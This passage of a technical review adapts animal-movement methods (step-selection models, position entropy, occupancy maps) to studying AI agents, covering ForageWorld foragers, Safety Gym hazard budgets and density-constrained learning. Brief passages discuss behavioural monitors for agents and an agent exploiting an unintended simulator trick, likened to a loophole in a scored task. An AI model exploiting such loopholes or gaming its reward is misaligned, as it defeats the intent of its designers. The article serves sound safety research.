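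Adding one unit of a feature multiplies the odds of a step by $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the feature's coefficient, so a coefficient of zero means indifference to that feature. Steep slopes had a coefficient of −2.189 for the elk, so the odds of a step across one were about a ninth of those for a similar step on gentler ground.

The integral rarely has an exact solution, because the landscape is irregular. Fortin and colleagues' random steps approximate it. If an analyst draws *J* random steps from φ, common moves already appear more often in the sample, and φ drops out of the formula. The probability of the observed step, numbered 0, is then approximately

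$$\frac{e^{\beta\cdot h_0}}{\sum_{j=0}^{J}e^{\beta\cdot h_j}}.$$

The analyst multiplies these fractions across all observed steps and finds the coefficients that make the product largest. This method is conditional logistic regression, which medical researchers also use to compare each patient with matched controls.

The analyst needs many random steps when a feature is rare. Fortin and colleagues used 200 per observed step because aspen covers less than 1 per cent of the elk's winter range. If a hazard takes up 0.5 per cent of a robot's surroundings and the analyst draws only 20 alternatives per observed step, about 90 per cent of those sets of 20 will contain no hazard. Published studies have used from 2 to 200, and Michelot and colleagues advise increasing the number until the estimates stabilise. If an agent has only four possible actions, the analyst can list them all instead of sampling.

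When φ is taken from observed movements, it contains some of the preference it is supposed to exclude, because animals linger where conditions are good and so take shorter steps than they would on featureless ground. *Integrated step selection analysis* (Avgar, Potts and colleagues, 2015) estimates movement and preference together. It adds step length, its logarithm and the turning angle to the features, then uses their coefficients to correct the kernel. Suppose a robot's recorded steps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 metres, and step length gets a coefficient of 0.1. The corrected mean is 1/(1/2 − 0.1) = 2.5 metres, which is the average step the robot would take if nothing attracted or repelled it. The method can also test whether the robot moves faster at certain times or in certain places, which conditional logistic regression with a fixed kernel cannot do.

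### The same formula in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement-learning methods discourage an agent from becoming too predictable or straying too far from a default policy π₀. In such a method, the agent chooses its action probabilities π in state *s* to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\alpha\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}.$$

The action value *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the return the agent expects, minus any later penalties, if it takes action *a* now and follows its policy afterwards. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy is from the default, and the temperature α sets how heavily that distance is penalised. If the default gives all actions equal probability, the penalty amounts to a reward for randomness, or entropy, which is why the policy is called entropy-regularised.

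Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, while keeping their sum at 1, gives

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}}.$$

This has the same form as the step-selection model, with the default policy in place of the movement kernel and the action value divided by the temperature in place of β·*h*. The guppy model of Schafer and colleagues also has this form, but uses expected future costs instead of values.

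A step-selection model can summarise any agent that chooses with some randomness, however it was trained. We can read a coefficient as a difference in value only if the agent chooses roughly as this formula describes.

### Why a coefficient is not a reward

Action values include expected later penalties, so an agent may avoid a place that carries no penalty itself. Suppose a hall has three doors, equally likely by default. One opens into a wet room, which carries a penalty of 2 and ends the run. Another opens into a dry corridor whose only exit is the wet room. The third leads outside, which ends the run without a penalty. With no discounting and a temperature of 1, the corridor and the wet room both have an expected total penalty of 2. The agent takes each of those doors 11 per cent of the time and goes outside 79 per cent of the time. A step-selection model gives the corridor and the wet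 room the same coefficient, −2, even though only the wet room carries a penalty.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the immediate rewards or costs behind such choices. In Schafer and colleagues' model, the immediate cost $r_i$ of a state follows from the expected total costs *v*:

$$r_i=v_i+\log\sum_j \bar p_{ij}\,e^{-\gamma v_j},$$

where $\bar p_{ij}$ is the default probability of moving from *i* to *j* and γ is the discount factor. For the corridor this gives 2 + log(*e*⁻²) = 0, as it should.

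Knowing the agent's costs lets us predict its behavior in a changed building. If a builder gives the corridor a second exit that leads straight outside and is equally likely by default, the corridor's expected total cost falls to 0.57. The agent should then avoid the corridor much less, even though its costs haven't changed, so the old coefficient of −2 would overstate its avoidance.

To gain this extra knowledge, the analyst has to know the default movements and the discount factor, and has to assume that the agent plans well. Even then, more than one set of costs may fit the agent's choices. If the hall had no door directly into the wet room, for example, a cost of 2 in the corridor would produce the same choices as a cost of 2 in the wet room. Schafer and colleagues cite a proof by Ng and Russell (2000) that the costs generally have no unique solution. Schafer's team also tried two different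 sets of default movements on the guppies and got similar results, which is some reassurance about that one assumption.

The designers of an artificial agent usually know the reward it trained on, but they may not know how it behaves near a hazard. They can often learn this from a description of its choices alone.

### Four moves, one into a hazard

Suppose an agent has four equally available moves and one of them leads into a hazard. Its safe moves all have a coefficient of zero. If the hazard has coefficient β, the probability of entering it is

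$$P=\frac{e^{\beta}}{3+e^{\beta}}.$$

| Hazard coefficient | Odds relative to one safe move | Chance of entering the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.30 | 9% |
| −0.2 | 0.82 | 21% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 25% |

A coefficient of −1.2 means the agent avoids the hazard about as strongly as the elk avoided aspen at a wolf index of 1.2. If the coefficient rises to −0.2, the agent has lost most of that avoidance, though it still enters the hazard less often than an indifferent agent would.

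In this simple case the coefficient is just another way to write the share of moves into the hazard. With 100 independent decisions before the change and 100 after it, we would expect 9 entries and then 21, and the coefficient would rise by about 2.4 times the standard error of that rise. The coefficient is more useful when the number of opportunities varies. Suppose a robot stands next to the hazard 1,000 times in the first month, with a coefficient of −1.2, and enters it 91 times. In the second month it works mostly elsewhere and stands there only 400 times, but its coefficient has risen to −0.2 and it enters 86 times. Entries have fallen slightly, while the risk at each opportunity has more than doubled. Entries will therefore increase if the robot's work later brings it back to the hazard as often as before.

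A model that includes distance to the hazard as a feature can give a warning before the first accident. Fortin and colleagues did something similar with roads, and found that elk within 6.6 kilometres of a road tended not to move towards it. For a robot near a staircase, every movement would help to show whether its tendency to avoid the stairs is weakening, even if the log contains no falls. The robot might be going closer for a harmless reason, such as a new shelf beside the stairs.

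Engineers who can read an agent's action probabilities can skip the regression. They can place a simulated copy of the agent next to the hazard and compare the probability of the dangerous move with that of a safe one. In the first row of the table these probabilities are 0.091 and 0.303, and the logarithm of their ratio is −1.2. Engineers need regression when they have only a log of actions, or when they want to summarise behaviour over thousands of states.

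The hazard coefficient can also rise for more than one reason. It equals a difference in value divided by the temperature, so it goes from −1.2 to −0.2 if the agent comes to expect less harm, or if the temperature rises sixfold while the expected harm stays the same. A higher temperature makes choices more random and shrinks all the agent's coefficients towards zero by the same factor, so it helps to include several features unrelated to the hazard and check whether their coefficients shrink too.

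### Which moves were available, and when

The results depend on which moves the analyst counts as available. Suppose a gate blocks the hazard half the time and the log does not record this. An agent that is indifferent to the hazard enters it on 25 per cent of its moves when the gate is open, or 12.5 per cent overall. An analyst who assumes all four moves are always possible estimates a coefficient of −0.85 and wrongly concludes that the agent avoids the hazard.

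A similar bias arises if the random steps are too short. Nicosia, Duchesne and colleagues (2016), in *A Multi-State Conditional Logistic Regression Model for the Analysis of Animal Movement*, note that these steps have to cover every distance the animal might travel. This is easy to check in a simulator with a fixed list of moves, but much harder for an agent that writes its own computer commands, because it could have written a practically unlimited number of them.

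The results also depend on the time between recorded positions. Fortin and colleagues expected their method to become less sensitive as this interval grew, because a straight line between positions would be a poorer approximation of the elk's actual path. Avgar and colleagues tested the effect by simulating animals and keeping only every hundredth position. The estimated preference for good habitat was well above the preference they had built into the simulation, because each recorded step combined the results of a hundred small choices. Coefficients from a log with one entry per minute therefore can't be compared with those from a log with one entry per second.

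The hazard may also come and go, but Fortin and colleagues' wolf index was an average over a whole winter, so it could not show how elk react when a pack arrives. *Elk prefer grassland meadows* (2005), in the Bulletin of the Ecological Society of America, describes a study that compared the same Yellowstone elk on days with and without wolves nearby. They preferred meadows when wolves were absent and avoided them when wolves were present. Preferences can also change with the time of day. Forrest, Pagendam and Bode (2025), in *Predicting fine-scale distributions and emergent spatiotemporal patterns from temporally dynamic step selection*, point out that many predictive models omit such short-term changes.

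### What the model leaves out

Grizzly bears, black bears and cougars also prey on these elk (Peterson, 2014). *Wolves for Yellowstone* (Boyce, 2018) describes the growing influence of bears, cougars and bison on what began as mainly an interaction between elk and wolves. If cougars and wolves use the same valleys, a model without cougars attributes the effect of both to wolves. The study was also observational, with no random assignment of wolves to valleys.

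A missing feature can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Avgar and colleagues simulated animals that preferred good habitat, then fitted a model that included the habitat at the end of each step and the average habitat along it, but left out step length. In landscapes where quality varied over short distances, the animals seemed to avoid good habitat along the way because they tended to stop when they reached it, so the data contained few steps that crossed good habitat and ended somewhere else. An analyst might similarly conclude that a robot avoids hazards when it actually stops whenever it reaches one.

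Another problem is that a single model can hide an agent's switches between kinds of behaviour. Suppose the agent's hazard coefficient is +1 for half its decisions and −1 for the other half. It enters the hazard on 48 per cent of its moves when the coefficient is +1 and 11 per cent when it is −1, but a single model fitted to the pooled data gives a coefficient of 0.21, close to indifference. Nicosia and colleagues' model lets an animal switch between hidden states, each with its own coefficients, and estimates from the track which state it was probably in. When fitted to data from bison in a Canadian park, the model separated areas used for foraging from areas used for travel.

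In the basic model, an animal responds only to its present surroundings and perhaps its last direction. In *Detecting seasonal episodic-like spatiotemporal memory patterns using animal movement modelling*, Thompson, Derocher and colleagues (2021) added a record of every earlier visit to each place. They compared four versions, in which animals moved at random, followed nearby resources, returned to old places after a regular delay, or combined the last two behaviors. Memory had a strong influence on the movements of Arctic grizzly bears. They also had to add a resting state, because without it the model misclassified animals that stayed put as using memory to return to where they had just been. The same error could occur with a robot that is waiting for instructions.

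### From single steps to the long-run map

The coefficients describe single steps, and do not directly give the share of time an agent will spend in a hazard. If the movement kernel is symmetric, so that a move from *x* to *z* is as likely as the reverse on featureless ground, the long-run distribution has a simple form:

$$p_{\text{long run}}(x)\;\propto\; w(x)\int \phi(z\mid x)\,w(z)\,dz,\qquad w(x)=e^{\beta\cdot h(x)}.$$

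An agent uses a place in proportion to the place's own attractiveness, *w*, multiplied by the average attractiveness of the places within reach. Suppose a water hazard has a coefficient of −1.2, so that *w* is 0.30 inside it and 1 elsewhere. The surroundings of a puddle much smaller than one step are as attractive as anywhere else, so the agent uses the puddle 0.30 times as much as dry ground of the same area. In a lake many steps wide, most places within reach of any point are also wet, so the figure falls to 0.30 squared, or 0.09. Avgar and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where the exponent on *w* rose from about 1.4 to about 2 as patches of habitat became larger.

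It is therefore misleading to multiply the coefficients by the features of each place and map the result. As *deepSSF Landscape Predictions* explains, such a map shows preference alone and treats every point as reachable in one step. A common solution is to simulate many long tracks from the fitted model and map those. *Inference in MCMC step selection models* (Michelot, Blackwell and colleagues, 2018) instead constructs a movement rule with a known long-run distribution. At each step, the model picks a random point near the animal, then chooses the next location from those around that point, with probability proportional to each location's long-run attractiveness. The coefficients then describe the long-run map directly, but only if the animal moves in roughly this way. For an artificial agent that can be restarted, it is usually easier to run the agent and record where it goes.

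### Neural networks in place of coefficients

An ordinary step-selection model finds only the kinds of effect its user specifies. If a robot approaches a hazard only when it is late and carrying a heavy load, the user has to include that combination in the model. Several recent models replace the weighted sum β·*h* with a neural network that can learn such combinations from the data.

*Predicting animal movement with deepSSF* (Forrest, 2025) presents a network that takes maps of the surroundings as input and gives a probability for each possible next location. One part of the network handles habitat preference and another handles movement, so a user can inspect the two separately. *Comparing SSF and deepSSF Predictions* (Forrest, 2025) compares the network with ordinary step-selection models on tracking data. The network predicted its training data better than those models did, but its performance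 dropped on new data. To account for memory, Cífka, Chamaillé-Jammes and Liutkus built MoveFormer, which uses the transformer architecture behind modern language models to learn from an animal's whole track.

*Analyzing animal movement using deep learning* (Fronville, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple network with an ordinary step-selection model on simulated tracks. Eight of the nine features influenced the animals' choices to different degrees, and three of the 36 possible pairs had an additional joint effect.

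| Average squared error of the estimated effects | Neural network | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| All effects | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Pairs with no joint effect | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Pairs with a real joint effect | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The network had lower error overall because it pulled uncertain estimates towards zero, which was right for most pairs. But this also made it less accurate than the ordinary model on the three real joint effects. In safety work, the aim is to find the rare combination that draws an agent into danger, and an underestimate could lead researchers to dismiss it as harmless noise.

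Networks can also show which individuals behave alike. Fronville and colleagues gave each animal a position in a two-dimensional space, and the network adjusted these positions during training so that animals with similar preferences ended up close together. In a simulation with 20 animals of four types, each type formed its own cluster. In data from eight wild boar in and around Berlin, the rural animals formed their own cluster and the urban ones were more spread out. The same technique could compare successive versions of an artificial agent, since a version whose preferences had changed would lie apart from the others.

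It is too early to say which kind of model predicts movement best. In *A Predictive Benchmark for Animal Movement Forecasting*, Kay and Beery (2026) tested traditional step-selection models and newer machine-learning methods on shared data from many species and regions. They found that accuracy varied substantially across settings.

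## Artificial foragers studied with the methods of animal behaviour

Researchers have been giving artificial agents tests from animal psychology since at least 2019. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated arena with 900 of these tests, covering skills such as spatial reasoning and tool use. An agent passes or fails each one, so the results show what it can do but not how it behaves over a long period with many options.

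In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) compared agents' behaviour with the marginal value theorem, under which a forager should leave a dwindling patch once its yield drops below the average for the environment. The agents stayed longer when the next patch was farther away, as animals do, but on average they left 15.8 steps later than the theorem's optimum. This delay was largely a sensible response to the training objective, which discounted later rewards and so made food at a distant patch count for less. Once the researchers allowed for discounting, the agents' leaving times were close to optimal.

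Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave their agents a harder problem, a large arena with water and predators as well as food.

### Staying alive in ForageWorld

The arena, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 cells. The agent starts in the centre and sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. Cows, its food, appear at fixed spots and become scarce where the agent has eaten many of them, so it has to move on and come back later. Lakes never run dry. Predators appear near food and chase the agent when they see it. The agent also has to sleep, and it cannot move while asleep. Every episode takes place in a new arena and usually ends with the agent's death.

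The reward at each step depends on whether four levels are above 5, or half their maximum:

$$R=0.1\left[1+\operatorname{sgn}(\text{health}-5)+\operatorname{sgn}(\text{food}-5)+\operatorname{sgn}(\text{drink}-5)+\operatorname{sgn}(\text{energy}-5)\right].$$

Here sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. An agent with all four levels above 5 earns 0.5. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the reward is positive only in that case, but by the printed formula an agent with two levels above 5 and two below still earns 0.1. Nobody showed an agent exploiting this small mismatch, and one that stayed hungry and thirsty would eventually lose health.

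The agents were neural networks with a recurrent memory, which carries information from one step to the next. Each trained for 3 billion steps across 1,024 parallel copies of the environment. The researchers also trained them to estimate their position relative to the start. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forager* that this training required the agent's exact position, which the agent could not observe. That information may not be available outside a simulator.

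For the behavioural analyses, Simmons-Edler and colleagues froze the network's weights and used arenas the agents had never seen. Freezing the weights stopped training, but the agents' memory kept changing during each episode, and their movements changed with it. A kernel estimate of an agent's long-run range requires its behaviour to be stationary, and freezing the policy doesn't ensure this if the agent has memory.

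### Entropy of position

One of the measures was the entropy of the agent's position, which summarises how evenly it spreads its time. If $p_i$ is the share of time in cell *i*, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

Entropy is zero for an agent that never leaves one cell and $\log_2 n$ for an agent that divides its time equally among *n* cells. The robot in the small water grid has an entropy of 2.19 bits, the same as if it divided its time equally among $2^{2.19}$, or about 4.6, cells. In ForageWorld the maximum is $\log_2 9{,}216$, or 13.2 bits.

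Entropy does not depend on which cell has which share of the robot's time. If the shares for the water and one of the dry cells along the top were swapped, the robot would spend four times as long in the water, but its entropy would still be 2.19 bits.

Entropy also depends on the length of the record. An agent that dies after 500 steps has visited at most 500 cells, so its entropy cannot exceed 9.0 bits. ForageWorld agents died sooner early in training, so a rise in their entropy could partly reflect longer lives. A fair comparison would use the same number of steps from each agent.

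An agent with a low value may be circling for points, or it may just be stuck. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the measure to language-model agents in a text game and proves a bound on an episode's entropy based on how many observations are repeats. In one game, an agent had to cool a mug but kept trying to go where it already was, and 31 of its 50 steps returned the message "Nothing happens." If we treat identical messages as the same state, the episode's entropy was at most 2.7 bits, compared with 5.7 if all 51 observations had differed. An agent trained with a penalty for repeats finished the same game in eight steps.

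High entropy doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has explored well, either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which an agent takes one of two actions and then stays where it lands. The first action leads to a room that reveals which of two possible worlds the agent is in. The second leads to one of two rooms at random and reveals nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first action produces a map with 0.47 bits of entropy and the second produces one with 1.37 bits, so an agent that maximises entropy picks the uninformative action.

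Position entropy also differs from the entropy of an agent's choices, which *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) calculates by applying the same formula to the possible next moves from a single state. An agent that always walks the same loop of 100 cells makes no random choices but has a position entropy of 6.6 bits. In ForageWorld, the agents' actions became less random during training even as they began to travel farther.

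### Loops, then direct routes

In a new arena, a trained agent first made a series of loops from its starting point, each in a new direction and reaching farther out, until it had seen most of the arena. It then walked directly between food patches it had already found, with some further exploration along the way. A single map of the whole episode would blend these two phases. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare the early loops to the search paths of ants and bees, but only by eye.

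They also used software made for animal tracks to sort movement into three types by step size and turning angle over seven-step windows. Short-range movement was common near food, and mid-range movement often coincided with predators. To find out whether the agents survived by fighting or fleeing, the researchers trained a version that could not hurt predators. These agents moved similarly and survived about as long, so the main defence was evasion.

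### Which patch to return to

A logistic regression, the part of the study closest to a step-selection model, predicts which food patch an agent will return to. It covers five agents and 7,978 observations, and describes each patch by the agent's past experience there. The odds in the table come from the published coefficients.

| Feature of the patch | Coefficient | Change in odds per unit |
|---|---|---|
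| Time since last visit | −0.598 | −45% |
| Cows seen there | 0.531 | +70% |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its position | 0.095 | +10% |
| Rate of predator encounters | −0.093 | −9% |
| Rate of eating | −0.080 | −8% |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | −6% |
| Rate of drinking | 0.007 | +1% |

The agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. They also avoided patches where they had met more predators, but this effect was much weaker. All effects except that of drinking are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The paper reports a mild preference for patches where the agent had spent longer, which is puzzling because the coefficient is negative.

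Here the alternatives are patches that the agent had visited before but did not choose. The published fit statistics imply that about half the observations are chosen patches and half rejected. The regression pools all of them, whereas a step-selection model would compare each chosen patch only with the others available at the same time.

The regression also has no term for the distance to each patch, so it has no equivalent of the movement kernel. A patch the agent left recently is probably close by. The strong preference for recent patches could therefore be a preference for short walks, rather than the result of the clearer memory that Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest in a 2026 blog post. Distance could also confound the effect of predators, because an agent that has fled a patch may now be far from it and would be less likely to return even if it had forgotten the chase.

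Another bias comes from how the researchers identified choices. They placed each choice 50 steps before the agent ate at a patch, which leaves out trips that ended without a meal. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a safe patch and a dangerous one and sets out for each 100 times, but predators drive it away from the dangerous one 10 times before it can eat. The log will contain 100 meals at the safe patch and 90 at the dangerous one. A step-selection model fitted to those meals would give the dangerous patch a coefficient of log 0.9, or −0.11, which is about as much avoidance as the study found.

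The standard errors treat all 7,978 observations as independent, although each agent contributed many from the same arena. For the Yellowstone elk, allowing for correlation roughly doubled some standard errors. If it did the same here, the *p*-value for predator avoidance would rise from 0.001 to about 0.09. The effects of recent visits and cows would still be highly significant.

To test whether the agents avoid places where they have met predators, engineers could run the same arena twice, add a predator at one patch in only one of the runs, and compare where the agent goes next. Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues (2025) used interventions of this kind in *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives*. They removed sensors from simulated fish, silenced their electric signals and changed the distribution of food to find out what caused the fish to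 forage together.

### The change near 20,000 iterations

Early in training, the ForageWorld agents stayed near their starting point for long periods, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues call a "fishing" strategy. At around 20,000 training iterations, or 1.3 billion steps, their behaviour changed abruptly in several ways. They began to travel much farther, both when exploring and when returning to patches, made tools far more often, and balanced food against water more strategically. Their defence against predators also started to improve, but gradually.

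The change in behaviour may have been more gradual than it appears, because the researchers logged progress only every 134 million steps. Its cause is also uncertain. The settings for the baseline agents place pruning, which removes most of the network's connections, at 20,000 and describe it as "mid-training". If that number refers to training iterations, pruning coincided with the change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that pruning left behaviour largely unchanged, so this may be a coincidence, but checking whether unpruned agents changed at the same time would help test that.

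According to the study, reward curves showed these transitions only partially. A rising curve indicates that agents are surviving better, but not that they have stopped waiting near the start and begun to travel. Final reward also hid a difference between agents that could see all around them and those that could see only ahead. The second group began long-distance exploration earlier in training and searched small areas more densely.

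This is good evidence that maps, paths and choice models can reveal a strategy that the score does not. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite AI safety as a motive, but they did not test whether these methods can reveal misbehaviour. They planted no loophole, labelled no behaviour as a violation and did not measure a false-alarm rate. The most dramatic change they found was an improvement, but a monitor that raised an alarm whenever behaviour changed would still have flagged it.

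To test the methods for safety, researchers could train some agents with a known flaw in their reward and others without it, then ask analysts to tell them apart without knowing which is which. They would need many agents, because even if analysts raised no false alarms about five agents without the flaw, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. It is also unclear how much such analysis would help the people in charge. *BXRL* (2026), which proposes a framework for explaining agents through their behaviour, leaves open whether these explanations improve decisions in safety-critical settings.

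### Follow-up work in 2026

In *ForagerSim*, Musil, Kotík and colleagues (2026) recreated a rat experiment in which food alternates between a home well and other wells chosen at random. Learning agents did surprisingly well in simple layouts but did worse than a human player in larger or more complex ones. The researchers also rebuilt the largest maze from a memory benchmark. Agents without memory could easily collect the objects in it if the order did not matter, so a high score on that version would not show that an agent remembers anything.

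Other researchers have applied methods from animal behaviour research to language-model agents. In *TerraLingua* (2026), an AI system reads the logs of simulated agents, tags behaviours such as foraging, predation and exploration, and checks its tags against the logs. The tags can be counted over time, much as a field biologist counts an animal's behaviours.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left 13 copies of a coding agent on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned task. The island reset every hour, but the agents kept written notes. The researchers watched replays and drew up a list of activities, which biologists call an ethogram, then had a language model label each transcript. They also made heatmaps of two agents' positions.

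One of these heatmaps shows an agent that never stood on a raised platform, probably because it didn't know how to reach one. It was the only agent whose notes didn't include the technique of jumping while moving. An analyst who fitted a step-selection model and counted the platforms as available might mistake this lack of knowledge for avoidance.

Six of the agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump. The designers had not known that their simulator allowed this. When they erased the technique from one agent's notes, the time it needed to land a block on the island's highest point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. The trick broke no rule, but a loophole in a scored task could work the same way. A map of the agent's position could easily miss such a loophole because it doesn't track the block, which makes the unusual movement.

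## Robots learning near marked hazards

The foraging experiments had no places marked as forbidden, so they could not show whether a map would reveal a violation. Benchmarks for safe exploration do mark such places. An influential early one is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks in which the simulator records every step a robot spends in a hazard. This gives an exact count to compare with a map.

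### Reward and cost in Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat floor, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The basic hazards are circles on the floor that a robot can move through. Some tasks add fragile vases, fixed pillars or moving objects. The simulator shuffles the layout before every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

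At each step the robot receives a reward for progress and a separate cost, which is 1 if it is doing something unsafe and 0 otherwise. A designer could subtract the cost from the reward, but would have to guess how heavily to weight it. Ray and colleagues instead set a budget *d*, and the agent maximises its reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]\le d.$$

The experiments used a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Lagrangian methods enforce this limit by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward. They raise λ while the average cost is over the limit and lower it otherwise.

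The table gives averages over 18 tasks. PPO and TRPO are standard learning methods that ignore the cost, and PPO's results equal 1 in every column. CPO, another constrained method, recalculates its penalty at every update.

| Method | Final return | Final cost above budget | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
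| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian learners finished close to the budget but lost most of the return. With Doggo, their return was at most 5 per cent of PPO's. Their cost during training was about a quarter of PPO's, though this measure also counts costs that the budget allowed. Ray and colleagues point out that learners of this type, which do not store past experience for reuse, must keep having accidents to learn about them.

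### Safe exploration in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists Safety Gym as archived. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, as the most widely used benchmark of its kind and introduces a much faster alternative.

Tomilin and colleagues tested seven cost-aware methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and none was best throughout. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit in 96 per cent of the 24 cases but had the highest safe return in only two. P3O, which increases its cost penalty when the agent exceeds the limit, had the highest safe return in eight but stayed within the limit in only 71 per cent. Learning from camera images remains largely unsolved. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, even when it ignored safety.

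Evaluating only the final policy can also miss unsafe behaviour during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods as they trained a simulated humanoid to obey a speed limit. All four finished within the safety budget, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. P3O's average excess over the whole of training was larger than the budget itself. Using fewer runs also makes the results less certain. With three runs per task, as in the original Safety Gym experiments, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 40 per cent either side of the average, compared with 22 per cent for five runs.

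Some newer methods directly control the cost incurred during training. The method in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) kept the cost of collecting data near or below the budget on robots with speed limits. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) tracks the cost as it accumulates, falls back on a known safe policy when necessary, and proves that this keeps exploration within budget under the paper's assumptions. On one of the original Safety Gym tasks, *RECREG* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.056 for a learner that ignored cost and 0.005 for one with a protective shield, whose return was 22 per cent lower. Robots that follow written instructions are still far from reliable. The best method in *SafeDojo* (2026) completed its task without a collision in 53 per cent of trials on the first level of one benchmark.

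### Hazard time as part of the map

In the small water grid, the map gave the expected hazard cost directly. On a continuous floor, this cost is the visitation density integrated over the hazard, multiplied by the length of the episode. If *p*(*x*) is the density of the robot's position, averaged over the *T* steps of an episode, and each step costs 1 inside the hazard area *H* and nothing outside, then

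$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]=\sum_t \Pr(x_t\in H)=T\int_H p(x)\,dx.$$

A budget of 25 steps in 1,000 allows at most 2.5 per cent of the density to lie over hazards.

Because Safety Gym moves its hazards between episodes, a map of floor positions pooled across episodes would mix visits to hazardous and safe ground. An analyst would need to map the robot's position relative to the hazards instead, for example its distance from the edge of the nearest hazard.

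The budget limits only the total number of steps in hazards, so a robot could spread its 25 steps over a dozen hazards or take them all in the worst one.

### Limiting the density directly

Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give each state its own limits. The agent maximises its return subject to

$$\rho_{\min}(s)\le\rho^\pi(s)\le\rho_{\max}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

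Here ρ is the occupancy measure summed over actions, without the factor 1 − γ, so it totals 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. An ordinary cost budget is a special case that limits one weighted total of this density. A designer could handle two or three hazards with separate budgets, but setting a different limit at every point of a continuous floor would require infinitely many budgets.

The method alternates between training the policy and measuring its density, by counting visits or, for continuous states, with a kernel density estimate. Each state has a penalty σ₊, which changes after every round:

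$$\sigma_+(s)\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \sigma_+(s)+\alpha\left[\rho^\pi(s)-\rho_{\max}(s)\right]\right).$$

In the next round, the agent trains on its usual reward minus this penalty. If the step size α is 10 and a state has a density of 0.08 against a limit of 0.05, its penalty rises by 0.3. If the density then falls to 0.04, the penalty falls by 0.1. The agent also gets a similar bonus for visiting states whose density is below their lower limit. Qin and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include a suitably curved objective, the procedure ends near the best permitted policy even if each round of training is imperfect.

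In the main experiment, electric vehicles crossed a map of Manhattan with 1,024 junctions and 137 charging stations, and had to keep enough charge without crowding any station. All the methods met the charge requirement, but only density-constrained learning kept every station shown within its limit, and it earned the highest reward. The test suited density-constrained learning because the other three methods could use the station limits only after the researchers converted them into cost budgets.

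The comparison on five standard robot tasks, two of them from Safety Gym, is more even. The method generally earned more reward than competing methods on these tasks while meeting the same limits. It also did best at keeping a motor from overheating and at spreading pesticide from a drone over five fields with different requirements. But Qin and colleagues saw occasional violations early in training and give no guarantee for that period, so their method can reach a safe policy without ensuring safe exploration.

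### Density that spills over the edge

A kernel density estimate can place a large share of a point's density inside a hazard when the robot was outside it. Suppose the robot is 0.3 metres from the straight edge of a hazard, and the analyst uses a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.5 metres. The edge is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 standard deviations from the kernel's centre. A Gaussian has 27 per cent of its area beyond that distance on one side, so the estimate assigns 27 per cent of this point's density to the hazard.

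| Distance outside the edge | Share in the hazard, bandwidth 0.5 m | Share in the hazard, bandwidth 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 42% | 16% |
| 0.3 m | 27% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 m | 16% | under 0.001% |
| 1.0 m | 2.3% | practically 0 |

If the robot spends 10 per cent of its time 0.3 metres outside the hazard's edge and the rest far away, the map shows it in the hazard 2.7 per cent of the time, when the true figure is zero. That is 27 steps in 1,000, enough to exceed the Safety Gym budget. When the robot is just inside the edge, the map understates its exposure. The two errors cancel only if the robot spends about as much time just inside the edge as just outside, which is unlikely once it has learned to avoid the hazard.

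Narrower bumps reduce the error but make the rest of the map noisier. With a complete log, it is better to count the steps on each side of the edge and smooth each side separately, so that no density crosses the edge. Density-constrained learning can have the same problem. If the limit inside a hazard is zero, a Gaussian estimate never quite satisfies it, so the penalty keeps growing even if the robot always stays outside.

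### One map for each checkpoint

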